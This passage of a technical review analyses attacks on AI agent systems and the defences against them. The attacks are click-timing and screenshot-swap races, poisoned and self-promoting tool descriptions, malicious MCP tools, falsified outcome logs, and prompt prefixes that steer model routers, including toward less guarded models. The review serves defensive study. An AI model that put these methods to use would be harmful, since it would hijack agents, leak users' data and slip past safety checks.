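These rates come from conditions that favoured the attacker. The test started each attack at a fixed time after the screenshot, whereas a real attacker would have to detect or guess when the agent took it. In the hidden-window test, a click also counted as a success if it landed in the attacker's own window. Such a click alone gains the attacker little, because a program running in the user's session can usually do much of what the user can do.

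The attacker's gain is clearer on Android, which isolates apps from one another. Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describe a malicious app with no dangerous permissions that shows the agent a harmless screen and waits for it to plan a tap. While the model is still reasoning, the malicious app brings a sensitive app to the front, and the tap lands there. The malicious app gets the agent to do something the app couldn't do itself, which makes the agent a confused deputy in Hardy's full sense. Qian and colleagues tested the attack on six widely used agents.

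Checking the screen again just before the click can stop most of these attacks. Xu's defence compares a new screenshot with the old one, both around the target and across the rest of the screen, and looks for suspicious new windows. In tests with Claude, it stopped all 180 attacks that used pop-ups or hidden windows, added less than 0.1 seconds per action and raised no false alarms in 30 normal runs. The 45 attacks that used the transparent layer changed nothing visible, so the defence stopped only one of them, by chance.

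Jiang and colleagues instead monitor the page's code and layout while the model is thinking, and cancel the click if anything relevant has changed. This blocked all 14 of their cases, with ten runs of each, and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds. Warning the model to watch for page updates made no measurable difference. Their monitor can't detect a desktop window that opens on top of the browser, so the two defences complement each other. The monitor may also interrupt an agent often on sites where adverts keep refreshing.

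Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers close the remaining gap by letting an agent attach a condition to a click, such as that the target's identity and position haven't changed. The browser would perform the click only if the condition still held. This resembles Hardy's remedy because the request would identify the intended object as well as a point on the screen.

### How does the two-channel guardrail work?

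Liu and colleagues' own defence checks whether a click looks dangerous or has a dangerous stated purpose. It runs outside the agent and handles each click before execution:

1. The guardrail receives the screenshot, the coordinates and the model's written reasoning for the click.
2. It cuts out a square of 100 by 100 pixels around the coordinates. A small model converts the square into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for similar images. The guardrail compares this with the embeddings of reference buttons that the operator has marked as restricted or permitted.
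3. It does the same with the reasoning, using reference sentences such as "reset all user credentials and passwords" and "acknowledge a routine alert notification".
4. It blocks the click if either check finds that the closest reference is a restricted one.

If x is the embedding of the new item, R the restricted references and P the permitted ones, a check objects when

max cos(x, r) > max cos(x, p), for r in R and p in P

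Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings match. Both checks together take about 14 milliseconds per click on a data-centre GPU, far less than the time the agent takes to choose an action.

The table gives the main results as F1 scores, which combine the share of bad clicks caught with the share of blocks that were justified. A perfect score is 1.

| Test | Cases | Image check alone | Text check alone | Both |
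|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,040, from 260 screenshots | 0.889 | Blocked every click | 0.915 |
| Neutral buttons | 20 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Scenarios from OS-Harm, a benchmark of harmful agent behaviour | 13 | Not given | Not given | 0.875 |

The image check works when dangerous controls look distinctive. In the neutral-button test, every button was plain grey and labelled with a word such as "Send" or "Run", so the image check caught nothing. The text check separated all ten dangerous cases from the ten safe ones, because the stated reasons were as different as "Sending stolen API keys to external server" and "Sending the weekly project status update". Stated reasons are unlikely to be so openly malicious in real attacks.

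On ScreenSpot-Pro, the text check was useless on its own because an instruction to select a drawing mode is neither safe nor dangerous, and the reasoning doesn't show where the click will land. When the reference sentences were grouped by application and the image check was primary, the text check caught 34 more wrong clicks without adding false alarms.

The headline score of 0.915 overstates how useful the guardrail would be in practice, because each screenshot in the test had three wrong clicks and one correct click. The guardrail caught 87.4% of the wrong clicks and blocked 11.2% of the correct ones. If its errors were independent, it would interrupt about nine in ten 20-click tasks in which the agent made no mistakes. If an agent missed with 5% of its clicks, about seven in ten blocks would be false alarms. An operator could send blocked clicks to a person or a stronger model, but most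 of that extra work would go to reviewing correct clicks.

The OS-Harm test has similar problems on a smaller scale. The guardrail blocked all seven harmful scenarios, but also two of the six safe ones, where the user did want to send an email and delete a file. Liu and colleagues say that only one of the seven catches was a mismatch, in which the agent meant to press "Cancel" but hit "Install Now". The guardrail blocked the other six because the button itself looked dangerous.

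The reference collection also needs careful upkeep. When it grew from 20 sentences to 40, the guardrail allowed 17% of safe OS-Harm scenarios under one scoring method, down from 50%, because some of the new dangerous examples resembled ordinary work.

### Can the guardrail trust its inputs?

Liu and colleagues treat the agent's runtime as untrusted, but the guardrail needs a screenshot, and they don't specify which component takes it. If the compromised runtime supplies it, ScreenSwap defeats the image check as well. The guardrail cuts out the square around the admin button, finds a picture of "Acknowledge Alert" there and permits the click. To prevent this, the guardrail has to capture the display itself, for instance from outside the agent's virtual machine. It must also control the only route by which clicks reach that machine, or the runtime could bypass the guardrail.

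The screenshot must also be recent. Xu points out that the guardrail doesn't check whether the screen has changed since the agent looked at it. A fresh, independent screenshot would solve much of this problem, and comparing it with the image that reached the model would reveal a ScreenSwap without needing reference buttons. Neither comparison would reveal a transparent layer.

The text check relies on the agent's account of its actions. To simulate a hijacked agent, Liu and colleagues replaced the reasoning in 50 samples with openly dangerous intentions, and the check caught all 50. It also wrongly blocked four of the 50 original explanations. A compromised runtime could send an innocent explanation instead, and a deceived agent may write one in good faith. In Liao and colleagues' tests, for example, the planted text presented the harmful step as part of a software installation. Qian and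 colleagues' Android attack includes a technique that leads the agent to rationalise the screen it has been switched to.

In two of Liu and colleagues' dashboard scenarios, the agent claimed to be performing a routine action but clicked the admin button. The text check passed both clicks because the stated reasoning was innocent, but the image check caught them because the button was styled as dangerous. In the neutral-button test, every harmful click came with openly harmful reasoning, so the test did not cover innocent reasoning paired with a neutral button. Neither check would have anything to detect in that case. Grounding errors and timing races regularly produce it, because the agent's intention is innocent and many consequential buttons look plain.

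The guardrail also checks only clicks, one at a time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't assess the text of an email or a terminal command, and that it would miss a series of harmless-looking clicks that together cause harm. They note that all 52 computer-use tasks in CUAHarm, another benchmark of harmful behaviour, take place in a terminal, where checking clicks is of little use. In the invoice example, suppose a fraudster has put a false account number on the roofer's bill. The browser agent types it into the bank's form, explains that it is paying the roofer as requested, and presses a grey Confirm button. The click lands on the button the agent intended, both checks pass, and the money goes to the fraudster.

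## How can a tool's description get it chosen?

A guardrail that checks clicks can't protect an assistant that pays a roofer by calling a payment tool, because that assistant never clicks. In most systems, the tool selector or the model chooses the payment tool based on the description each tool's developer has written.

A dishonest developer can write a flattering description to win work that an equally good competing tool would otherwise get. The description can also contain instructions that change how the agent uses other developers' tools. Most directly, the developer can give a tool an ordinary description and write code that steals or destroys data when the agent runs it.

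### Retrieval and selection

Systems with large catalogues usually choose a tool in two steps. An embedding model, called the retriever, computes embeddings of the request and of every tool document, and keeps the K documents closest to the request. A language model then reads these K documents and picks one. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, write the steps as:

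D_K = the K documents d in D with the highest Sim(f_q(q), f_d(d))

d* = E(q, D_K)

Here q is the request, D the catalogue, f_q and f_d the encoders for requests and documents, Sim a similarity measure such as cosine, and E the language model that makes the final choice. In an example from Shi and colleagues' conference slides, a user wants a New Year's gift under $80 with at least 4.5 stars. The retriever returns GiftTool, ProductSearch and ProductComparison, and the model picks ProductSearch because its description mentions filters for specific needs.

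The retriever measures how closely a tool's description resembles the request, and the model then weighs the claims in the descriptions it reads. Neither step tests whether ProductSearch has the filters its description claims. A tool must pass both steps to be chosen, and its developer writes the description used in both.

An attacker can also target only the first step, retrieval. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) adds a few tools with descriptions whose embeddings are positioned to displace the valid tools from the top K. The model then cannot select the right tool, even if it would have done so had that tool been retrieved.

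### Three attacks on the choice

Shi and colleagues presented their attack, ToolHijacker, at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studies a legitimate developer who wants more business than competitors. *Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies a malicious tool that collects personal data. The attackers in the three studies differ greatly in how much they know.

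| Study | What the attacker knows | Step attacked | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | The kind of task to capture and the format of tool documents | Retrieval and selection | 96.7% and 88.2% for GPT-4o on two catalogues |
| Sneh and colleagues | All competing tools, usage statistics and a sample of requests | Selection among tools already on offer | Average share of requests rises from about 20% to between 34% and 82% |
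| Mo and colleagues | Public collections of tools and requests | Selection | 81% to 95% across four models |

The ToolHijacker attacker is the most constrained. They can't see the catalogue, the retriever, the model or any real request, and they can't try the attack on the target system. So they build an imitation of the whole selection process, tune a description on it, and publish that description, hoping it also works on the real system. The attack usually worked, even when the imitation used a different model from the target. Across the eight models Shi and colleagues tested, the lowest success rate was about 70%, for Claude 3 Haiku.

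The malicious description has two parts. One resembles likely user requests, so that the retriever returns the tool, and the other persuades the model to choose it. Shi and colleagues tested each part separately on one task with GPT-4o. With only the first part, the retriever always returned the tool, but the model chose it just 5% of the time. With only the second, the retriever returned the tool 65% of the time and the model chose it 63% of the time, or nearly every time it was returned. With both parts, the attack succeeded 99% of the time.

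This also explains why cruder injections did badly. A description that only tells the model to name the tool succeeded in 6.0% of cases on one catalogue and 24.8% on the other, mostly because it doesn't resemble any request and so rarely reaches the model. A large catalogue gave little protection against the two-part version. A single malicious document among 9,650 benign ones reached the top five at least 95% of the time.

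Sneh and colleagues leave out retrieval and give the model five tools that can all do the job. In each of up to ten rounds, a language model rewrites one tool's name and description based on the share of requests for which that tool was chosen in earlier rounds. They compare this with a much simpler method that adds the same text to any description. The text calls the tool the most effective one for its purpose and claims that OpenAI and more than 100,000 users trust it.

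| Model | No attack | ToolTweak | Fixed boast |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

The fixed boast did better than ToolTweak on five of the six models, even though ToolTweak had the advantage of reporting its best result from several rounds on the same 100 requests. A developer therefore needs no special technique to bias these models. Five tools that split all the requests must average about 20% each, so the 20% in the first column doesn't show that the models were fair to begin with.

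Advertising in a tool description is hard to distinguish from an attack. A developer who calls a weather service "the most effective" breaks no security rule, and the user may still get a correct forecast. Such claims mostly harm competitors and users who end up with a worse or more expensive service.

Mo and colleagues' attack does more direct harm. They gave each agent a fictional user profile with 11 personal details, such as a name, address and phone number, and told it in its standing instructions not to disclose them. Their attacker repeatedly generates tool descriptions and keeps those a model picks most often. The agents chose the malicious tool, leaked personal data to it, and still completed the user's task almost as well as before, so a user would have had little reason to look for a problem. The attacker can also write the tool's schema, where a field for a phone number may look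 like a normal requirement of the service.

None of the three studies tested a current frontier model. ToolHijacker's targets all date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the models in the other two studies are small or cheap. Newer models may well discount boasts better, but they still have to choose between tools from the developers' own descriptions. Even a more capable model can't check from the text alone whether a service has 100,000 users.

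### Why did the defences miss these descriptions?

Shi and colleagues tested ToolHijacker on two models that other researchers had trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. It succeeded up to 99.6% of the time against the first, StruQ, and roughly 87% to 97% against the second, SecAlign. These defences depend on separating instructions, which the model should follow, from data, which it should only use. A tool description is data that the model is supposed to base its decision on, so it can get the tool chosen without containing any instructions.

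Known-answer detection failed for a similar reason. It places a small test instruction before a suspicious text and checks whether the model still carries out that instruction. This catches text that takes over the model completely, but the malicious descriptions stayed close to the task, and the test detected none of them. The example in the conference slides is less subtle. Its finished description still includes an instruction to prefer the tool for every query, which a human reviewer would probably notice.

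A perplexity filter flags text that a language model rates as improbable, which often indicates machine-optimised wording. At a threshold that flagged fewer than 1% of benign documents, it missed 90% of the malicious documents made with the method that leaves the most unnatural wording. DataSentinel, another detector, also missed most of these.

Sneh and colleagues had better results with perplexity filtering and with paraphrasing, in which a model rewrites each description before the agent reads it. Both made the agents' choices more even. Paraphrasing seems more promising, since a rewrite can keep what the tool does and drop the praise. But the paraphrasing model needs a firm rule about which claims to drop, because "over 100,000 users" looks like a fact. It also has to read the attacker's text, so an attacker who knows about it can write text to manipulate that model instead.

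Mo and colleagues found that MCP's fixed format for tool documents didn't stop their attack either. This is unsurprising, because the format controls where the developer's text goes, not whether it is true.

### A tool that does harm without running

A malicious tool description can do damage even if the agent never chooses that tool, as Trail of Bits warned. The security company Invariant Labs named this tool poisoning in 2025. Its researchers Beurer-Kellner and Fischer found, as Sneh and colleagues recount, that a description from one MCP server can change how an agent uses another server's tools, which can let an attacker read secrets and private messages.

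*MindGuard* (2025) divides the results into two patterns. In explicit invocation hijacking, the agent calls a legitimate tool that has nothing to do with the user's request. In implicit parameter manipulation, the agent calls the right tool with the wrong arguments. Suppose the description of an installed currency converter contains a false notice that the roofer has changed banks. Without ever running the converter, the agent could then call the bank's real payment tool with the right amount but the attacker's account number.

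A permission system that watches what each tool does will find nothing wrong with the converter, and the payment tool is authorized to make payments. The agent is again a confused deputy. A check has to compare the payment tool's arguments with their proper source, here the account number on the invoice. Offering the agent fewer tools would also help, because its context would contain fewer descriptions written by strangers.

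A server can change its list of tools after a user has approved them. A developer may publish an honest description, wait until enough users have approved it, and then replace it with a poisoned one. Security researchers call this a rug pull. A client can defend against it by storing a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved tool document and asking the user to approve the document again if it changes.

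A fingerprint only shows that the description hasn't changed. If the tool runs on the developer's server, the developer can replace the code behind an unchanged description, and the user's client can't detect this. A fingerprint also doesn't help if the original description was poisoned and the user approved it without reading it closely, which is likely when a server offers dozens of tools.

### Malicious code behind an ordinary description

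In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) study what happens once the agent runs a malicious tool. They point out that a full attack has to meet three conditions: the user installs the tool, the agent selects it, and its code does something harmful. Work such as ToolHijacker covers only the first two. Installed tools often run on the user's device with the agent's privileges, which may include access to the files that hold the agent's memory and the user's passwords. Such a tool sees the user's conversation only if the agent passes it as an argument.

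Hu and colleagues list 13 harmful behaviours, including sending files to a remote server, planting false records in the agent's memory, encrypting files and using up the computer's processing power. They had language models write tools that carry out each behaviour. A test program ran every tool in a sandbox, rejected those that didn't work or were too similar to earlier ones, and prompted the model to try again. Commercial models with their safety training intact also produced working tools for all 13 behaviours, at an average cost of one to three US cents per tool.

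The result was 1,300 standalone malicious tools. Hu and colleagues also inserted the malicious code into 5,727 real tools from public marketplaces to make Trojans that still perform their advertised functions. They checked 130 of the Trojans by hand, and both the useful and the harmful functions worked in all of them.

They then ran six scanners on the malicious tools and on 1,147 repositories of real tools that they treated as harmless. VirusTotal, Bandit and Semgrep are general code or malware scanners, and the other three are made for agent tools. The table gives overall averages, calculated from Hu and colleagues' results for each behaviour and each tool category.

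| Scanner | Standalone tools caught | Trojans caught | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Semgrep | 1% | 43% | 17% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 15% | 37% | 36% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 41% | 37% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 30% | 37% | 0.6% |
| Bandit | 59% | 86% | 63% |
| Flagged by any of the six | 74% | 92% | 66% |

The scanners from AntGroup and Tencent flagged Trojans about as often as they flagged harmless repositories, so their alarms are almost useless for judging whether a real tool contains a Trojan. Bandit flagged far more of the Trojans, but it checks for insecure code in general and also flagged most of the harmless repositories. Some of those alarms may point to genuine flaws, but that doesn't make them more useful for finding malicious developers.

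Hu and colleagues report an accuracy of 81.4% for the combined scanner, the highest in their comparison. But about 86% of the samples were malicious, so a scanner that flagged everything would have scored higher. On a real marketplace, most tools are presumably harmless. If 100 out of 10,000 were Trojans, the combined scanner would catch about 92 and raise some 6,500 false alarms. Cisco's scanner would catch only about 37, but with around 60 false alarms, few enough for a team to review. Cisco's scanner did well on code that sends data to a remote server but missed every tool that planted false records in a database.

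The rates for standalone tools are low partly because of how the test defines malice. A function that deletes a file is malicious only if the user didn't want the file deleted, and the code alone may not show this. A scanner would have to compare the code with the tool's description. It can't do this for a tool that runs on the developer's server, because it can't read the code there.

### Choosing tools by their record

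Since descriptions are so easy to manipulate, a selector might do better to rely on how tools have performed. Chen and colleagues' method, OATS, does this, but its goal is to make selection more accurate without making it slower. They didn't test it against attackers.

An honest tool can rank below an irrelevant one because its developer described it badly. In the test data, a tool called buildbetter retrieves meeting transcripts, but its description is an advertising line about chatting with "the knowledge of all your calls". When a user asks for the transcript of last week's strategy call with the executives, buildbetter gets a similarity of 0.276. QuiverQuantitative, which provides data on share trading and lobbying by members of Congress, gets 0.337 and ranks first.

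OATS leaves the description alone and moves the tool's embedding. For each tool it collects the past requests for which the tool was retrieved and turned out to be right (Q⁺), and those for which it was retrieved but wrong (Q⁻). It then computes a new embedding:

ê = (1 − α) · e(d) + α · ē(Q⁺) − β · ē(Q⁻)

Here e(d) is the embedding of the description, and ē(Q⁺) and ē(Q⁻) are the average embeddings of the two sets of requests. The attraction α is 0.3 and the repulsion β is 0.1. OATS rescales the result to length 1. It makes three passes, collecting new outcomes each time because the rankings have changed. From the second pass on, it prevents sudden swings by averaging the new embedding with the previous one, which Chen and colleagues call momentum.

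Four successful requests and seven unsuccessful ones were enough to correct buildbetter's ranking. Its similarity to the request rose from 0.276 to 0.440, while QuiverQuantitative's rose only from 0.337 to 0.343, so buildbetter, the right tool, ranked first.

On MetaTool, the collection of 199 tools, the right tool came first for 83.0% of requests, up from 71.6%. NDCG@5, a score for how high the right tools rank among the first five, rose from 0.869 to 0.940, where 1 is perfect. On the 2,413 tools from ToolBench, the gain was much smaller, from 0.834 to 0.848, and a simple method that counts shared words did slightly better, at 0.853. In both tests, the "outcomes" were labels from human annotators. A deployed system would have to infer them from signals such as whether the user seemed satisfied, which are noisier and easier to fake.

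OATS offers some protection against exaggerated descriptions because it gives less weight to what a developer claims. Exaggerating a tool's abilities doesn't change its record, and a tool chosen for requests it can't handle should move away from them. The protection is limited because the description still has a weight of 0.7 in a single pass, and a new tool without a record depends on it entirely. OATS also covers only retrieval, so the model that makes the final choice still reads the descriptions and may be influenced by exaggerated claims.

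A tool can have a good record and still be unsafe. Hu and colleagues' Trojans do their advertised job, and Mo and colleagues' agents completed their tasks while they leaked data. If a log recorded only whether the user got the right result, all these runs would count as successes, and OATS would recommend the tools more often.

### What if the record is false?

An attacker who can add false successes to the log can move a tool's embedding without touching its description. A simplified case in two dimensions shows by how much. Let the tool's embedding be (1, 0) and that of the target request (0, 1), so that the similarity is 0 and the tool has nothing to do with the request. Suppose that all its logged successes are for that request, and ignore negative examples and momentum. One pass gives:

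ê = 0.7 · (1, 0) + 0.3 · (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3)

This vector has length √(0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.76. After rescaling, its similarity to the request is 0.3 / 0.76 ≈ 0.39. In the transcript example, 0.39 would have beaten every tool before refinement and come second to buildbetter afterwards. Real embeddings have 384 dimensions, so the comparison is only a rough guide, but the shift is large enough to affect which tool is chosen. If the false successes stay in the log for all three passes, the similarity reaches about 0.65, even with momentum.

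If a tool has no other record, four false entries move its embedding about as far as four thousand, because the rule uses an average. Near-identical requests also move it further than varied ones, since the average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter, and the rule doesn't rescale it. The embedding of a new tool with a few copies of one request in its log therefore moves further than that of an honest tool that has served many kinds of users. An operator could reduce this effect by requiring a minimum number of successes from separate, established accounts before a tool's embedding moves.

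OATS logs outcomes only for tools that the retriever returned, so an attacker's tool with a similarity of 0 would rarely have any logged. This wouldn't stop an attacker who can write to the log. Other attackers could first use a ToolHijacker-style description to get the tool into the top K, then submit requests from their own accounts and report that they were satisfied. If the system infers success from the tool's reply, the attacker doesn't need the accounts, because the tool can report success itself.

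As a safeguard, OATS accepts the new embeddings only if they improve Recall@K on a separate set of requests. Recall@K measures how often the right tools appear among the top K. Chen and colleagues conclude that OATS can't make the system worse. That holds at most for the average over that set, because OATS accepts or rejects all the embeddings together. On MetaTool, refinement raised Recall@5 from 95.8% to 98.6%. On a validation set as large as their test set of 1,287 requests, a gain that size would let an attacker push the right tool out of the top five for about 35 requests before the overall figure stopped improving.

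The attacker may not need to push the right tool out of the top five. If the malicious tool takes third place and the right tool slips from third to fourth, Recall@5 stays the same. Both tools then reach the model, and the persuasive part of the malicious description can get the malicious tool chosen. If the validation labels come from the same falsified log, the gate may even count the attack as an improvement.

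To notice such an attack, the gate would have to examine each tool separately, using labels from people the operator trusts. It could hold back any tool that suddenly ranks high for requests its description doesn't cover. But the same thing happened to buildbetter, so a person would have to review the cases the gate holds back.

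## How can a request be steered to the wrong model?

After the tool selector attaches its tools, a language model decides how to use them. A model router picks that model based on the request, usually to save money. Anyone who can add text or pictures to the request can therefore try to influence the choice.

### Routing by a threshold

Most of the routers that researchers have attacked choose between two models, a cheap weak one and an expensive strong one. A scoring function S estimates how much a request x needs the strong model, and the router compares the score with a threshold τ:

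weak model if S(x) < τ, strong model otherwise

The operator sets the threshold τ by scoring a sample of typical requests. Setting τ at the median score, for example, sends half of them to the strong model. The scoring function has to be fast and cheap, or it would cancel the savings from routing. An attacker therefore only has to fool a small classifier to change which model answers.

A cascade makes the decision later. The weak model answers first, and the system calls the strong model only if that answer looks unreliable.

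### A prefix that works on any question

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, looked for a short prefix that makes a router send whatever follows it to the strong model. The prefixes are typically ten nonsense tokens, made of word fragments, numbers and bits of code. An automatic search finds them by looking for text that the router scores as very complex. The search doesn't use any particular question, so an attacker can run it once and put the same prefix in front of every request. Adding a question often lowers the score somewhat, but the score starts so high that it usually stays above the threshold for the strong model.

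A customer could use such a prefix to get expensive answers at the lower price, and a saboteur could use it to run up a company's bill.

Shafran and colleagues tested four open-source routers, each set to send about half of all requests to the strong model. The table shows the share of requests that moved from the weak model to the strong one when the attacker had full knowledge of the router.

| How the router scores a request | Open-ended questions | Multiple-choice questions | School mathematics |
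|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to past questions | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Matrix factorisation, which estimates how well each model suits the question | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| Small text classifier (BERT) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 73% | 95% | 94% |

The attack is less effective when the attacker has to build the prefix on a router other than the target. The average fell to about 70%, and one combination of routers gave only 16%. Doubling the prefix to 20 tokens raised the average to 81%.

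The nonsense rarely worsened the models' answers. In a smaller test with GPT-4 as the strong model, accuracy on the mathematics questions rose from 62–68% to 85–90% because more of them reached GPT-4.

In late 2024, Shafran and colleagues also tried their prefixes on commercial routing services without knowing how the services worked. On Unify, the prefixes moved 79% to 91% of the weak model's requests to the strong one and multiplied the cost by about 1.7. On OpenRouter, 9 of the 40 prefixes sent every request to GPT-4o, at more than eight times the original cost, and the others had no effect. NotDiamond was more robust, and the prefixes moved only 15% to 21% of the weak model's requests. However, it already sent 82% of ordinary requests to the strong model, so fewer were left to redirect.

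### Why didn't plain instructions work?

Shafran and colleagues also tried telling the router to treat the question as difficult, but most of the four wordings they tested failed. The matrix-factorisation router never moved a request up to the strong model in response. On the mathematics questions, it sent the weak model every request that would otherwise have gone to the strong one.

These routers turn the text into a score rather than carrying out instructions as a chatbot does, and a polite English sentence about difficulty may resemble the easy requests in their training data. The results were erratic, though, and one wording written by Google's Gemini moved at least 98% of requests up on the BERT classifier.

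Plain words may work better for steering a request to a weaker model. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 report by the company Adversa AI about GPT-5, which has its own router. According to the report, a short phrase asking for a quick reply could send a harmful request to a faster and less secure model.

A router that is a general language model would be more exposed to such instructions. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends basing the decision on information that the application controls, such as the type of task the calling program declares. It also warns of a slower attack on routers that learn from their own past decisions, in which attackers submit requests meant to bias the next round of training. This is much the same weakness as the falsified log in tool selection.

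### Filters and their costs

The nonsense prefixes look odd, so a perplexity filter catches them easily. For one router, a filter flagged 97% of the altered requests and 3% of the normal ones. But when Shafran and colleagues also searched for prefixes that looked natural, the same filter caught none of the altered requests in the example they tested. The new prefixes still moved between 51% and 100% of requests to the strong model, depending on the router and the type of question.

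Asking a language model to check or paraphrase each request might work better, but it adds a model call to every request, and the router is meant to reduce those calls. It takes less computation to watch for users whose requests reach the strong model unusually often and give them a stricter threshold, but an attacker can get around this by opening new accounts.

Monitoring users could also penalize innocent people who use computer-use agents. If an agent reads a web page that contains the prefix, the resulting requests come from its user's account, so a stricter threshold would punish the victim. Shafran and colleagues leave such indirect attacks to future work, so it is unknown how well a prefix would work in the middle of a long page.

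### Higher costs, worse answers and weaker safeguards

According to Zhang and colleagues, an attacker may aim to raise costs by sending simple requests to the strong model, worsen answers by sending difficult requests to the weak model, or send a harmful request to a model that is less likely to refuse it.

They tested the same four routers with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. The table gives the share of requests that the attack moved to the intended model when the attacker could read the router's scores. The first two columns use mathematics questions, and the third uses 250 harmful prompts.

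| Router | Higher cost | Worse answers | Less guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 98.6% | 74.2% | 23.4% |
| Matrix factorisation | 99.2% | 94.8% | 92.4% |
| Similarity to past questions | 89.6% | 71.4% | 44.8% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 85.8% | 10.4% | 8.7% |

Steering requests to a weaker model is harder than steering them to a stronger one, probably because almost any strange text makes a request look more complex. Shafran and colleagues found the same when they reversed their attack to steer requests to the weaker model. Against the fine-tuned language model, the reversed attack moved far more requests to the stronger model than to the weaker one.

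Where steering down worked, it made the system much less accurate and more likely to give harmful answers. With the matrix-factorisation router, the system's score on the mathematics questions fell from 38% to 15%, close to the 14% that Mixtral gets alone. The share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer rose from 42.8% to 73.4%.

Zhang and colleagues also report an attack that they say needs no knowledge of the router. Its success rates were 41% to 90% for raising costs and 18% to 77% for worsening answers. However, they chose the attack's example questions with the help of the same four routers they then attacked, so an attacker without access to those routers would probably do worse.

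The first two aims also require an attacker who intercepts other people's requests and adds the prefix in transit. A dishonest routing service could do this, but it could also do much more harm than changing the model. The third aim requires only a malicious user, which makes it the most realistic of the three.

### How does RerouteGuard detect a prefix?

RerouteGuard checks each request before it reaches the router. Zhang and colleagues trained it on pairs of requests to tell whether the two are the same kind (both normal or both altered) or mixed. In use, it compares a new request with four requests known to be normal, and blocks the new request if it classifies most of the pairs as mixed. This takes about 0.009 seconds.

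A simpler version of the detector that judged each request alone wrongly flagged more than 85% of the normal multiple-choice and mathematics questions, whereas the version trained on pairs of requests was 99% to 100% accurate on all four test sets. Its accuracy was 96% on 11,421 unaltered but difficult questions, so it would block about one in 25 of the requests that most need the strong model. An operator could reduce the harm by sending blocked requests to a fixed model instead of rejecting them.

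The detector was tested on new prefixes, but these were produced by the same three methods as its training prefixes. The test therefore shows that it recognises known kinds of attack, but is weaker evidence that it would recognise a new kind. Zhang and colleagues also report the drop in attack success only for attacks that raise costs, although attempts to reach a less guarded model matter more for safety.

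RerouteGuard was tested against two adaptive attackers. The first could read the detector's scores and tried to keep them low, but never succeeded. The second also had the detector's internal parameters and succeeded in 26% to 32% of cases, compared with 86% to 99% when there was no detector. Both used one fixed balance between fooling the router and evading the detector, so a more persistent attacker might well do better. Operators who use RerouteGuard should keep the trained detector private.

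### A router for clicks

Adaptive VLM Routing, Liu and colleagues' system for routing between vision-language models (VLMs), applies these ideas to computer-use agents. It chooses a model for each step based on a difficulty score and a check of the small model's confidence.

To score difficulty, the router embeds the action's description and the small square of screen around the proposed click. It compares both embeddings with stored examples of hard cases, such as a small icon in a crowded toolbar, and uses the higher of the two similarities as the difficulty d. Clearly easy steps go straight to the small model.

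For the others, the router sends the full prompt to the small model and looks at the probabilities it gives to the tokens in its reply. If ℓ is the average log-probability, the confidence is

conf = (ℓ + 3) / 3

The small model keeps the step if its confidence reaches a threshold that rises with difficulty:

τ(d) = 0.80 + 0.12 · d

A reply with an average log-probability of −0.3 has a confidence of 0.90. This meets the threshold of 0.86 for a step of medium difficulty, but not the threshold of 0.92 for the hardest steps.

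This average can hide uncertainty about where to click. Most tokens in a reply are fixed formatting that the model predicts easily, and only a few give the coordinates. Suppose a reply has 26 tokens that are certain and four coordinate tokens with a probability of only 22% each. The average log-probability is about −0.2 and the confidence 0.93, so the small model would keep even the hardest step, although it is close to guessing where to click. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest giving the coordinate tokens more weight, but they haven't done so yet.

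The router also uses memory, adding notes from earlier sessions to the small model's prompt, such as where the Save button is in a given program or which click missed last time. In Liu and colleagues' data, such notes raised the small model's average confidence from 0.83 to 0.96, which was high enough for the router to keep every step on that model.

If an attacker planted a wrong button position in the agent's memory, the small model could become more confident about a wrong click, making the router less likely to consult the large model. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, but attacks such as MINJA show that attackers can plant entries in an agent's memory.

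### What are the savings based on?

The savings of up to 78% are projections. The evidence on confidence behind them comes from 20 text-only turns in five tasks, which included shell commands and questions such as "Who is my team lead?". Liu and colleagues used these turns to estimate how often an agent would need the large model for clicks, and they say the estimate needs testing.

A more serious problem is that the projected accuracy doesn't match the method Liu and colleagues describe. In the 78% scenario, the small model gets 29.0% of clicks right on ScreenSpot-Pro, the large one gets 43.6% right, and the router escalates 10% of steps. They say they take the weighted average of the two accuracies, which is 0.9 · 29.0 + 0.1 · 43.6 ≈ 30.5%, but their table gives 42.8%. Even a perfect router that escalated only steps the small model would miss and the large one would get right could reach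 at most 29 + 10 = 39%. Memory might make the small model more accurate, but the calculation doesn't include that. The claim that the system stays within two percentage points of the large model is therefore unsupported.

The cost formula itself is sound. If the router escalates a share α of the steps, the expected cost per step is

E[c] = (1 − α) · c_S + α · (c_probe + c_L)

Here c_S and c_L are the costs of a call to the small and the large model, and c_probe is the cost of the confidence check. Liu and colleagues' example has a tenfold price gap, a check that costs 10% of a large-model call, and 20% escalation. With c_L = 1, this gives:

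0.8 · 0.1 + 0.2 · (0.1 + 1) = 0.30

So the operator saves 70%. With these prices, the saving is simply 90% minus the escalation rate.

If an attacker forces every step to escalate, α equals 1 and each step costs 0.1 + 1 = 1.10, which is 10% more than using the large model throughout. An operator who budgeted 0.30 per step would pay nearly four times the planned amount.

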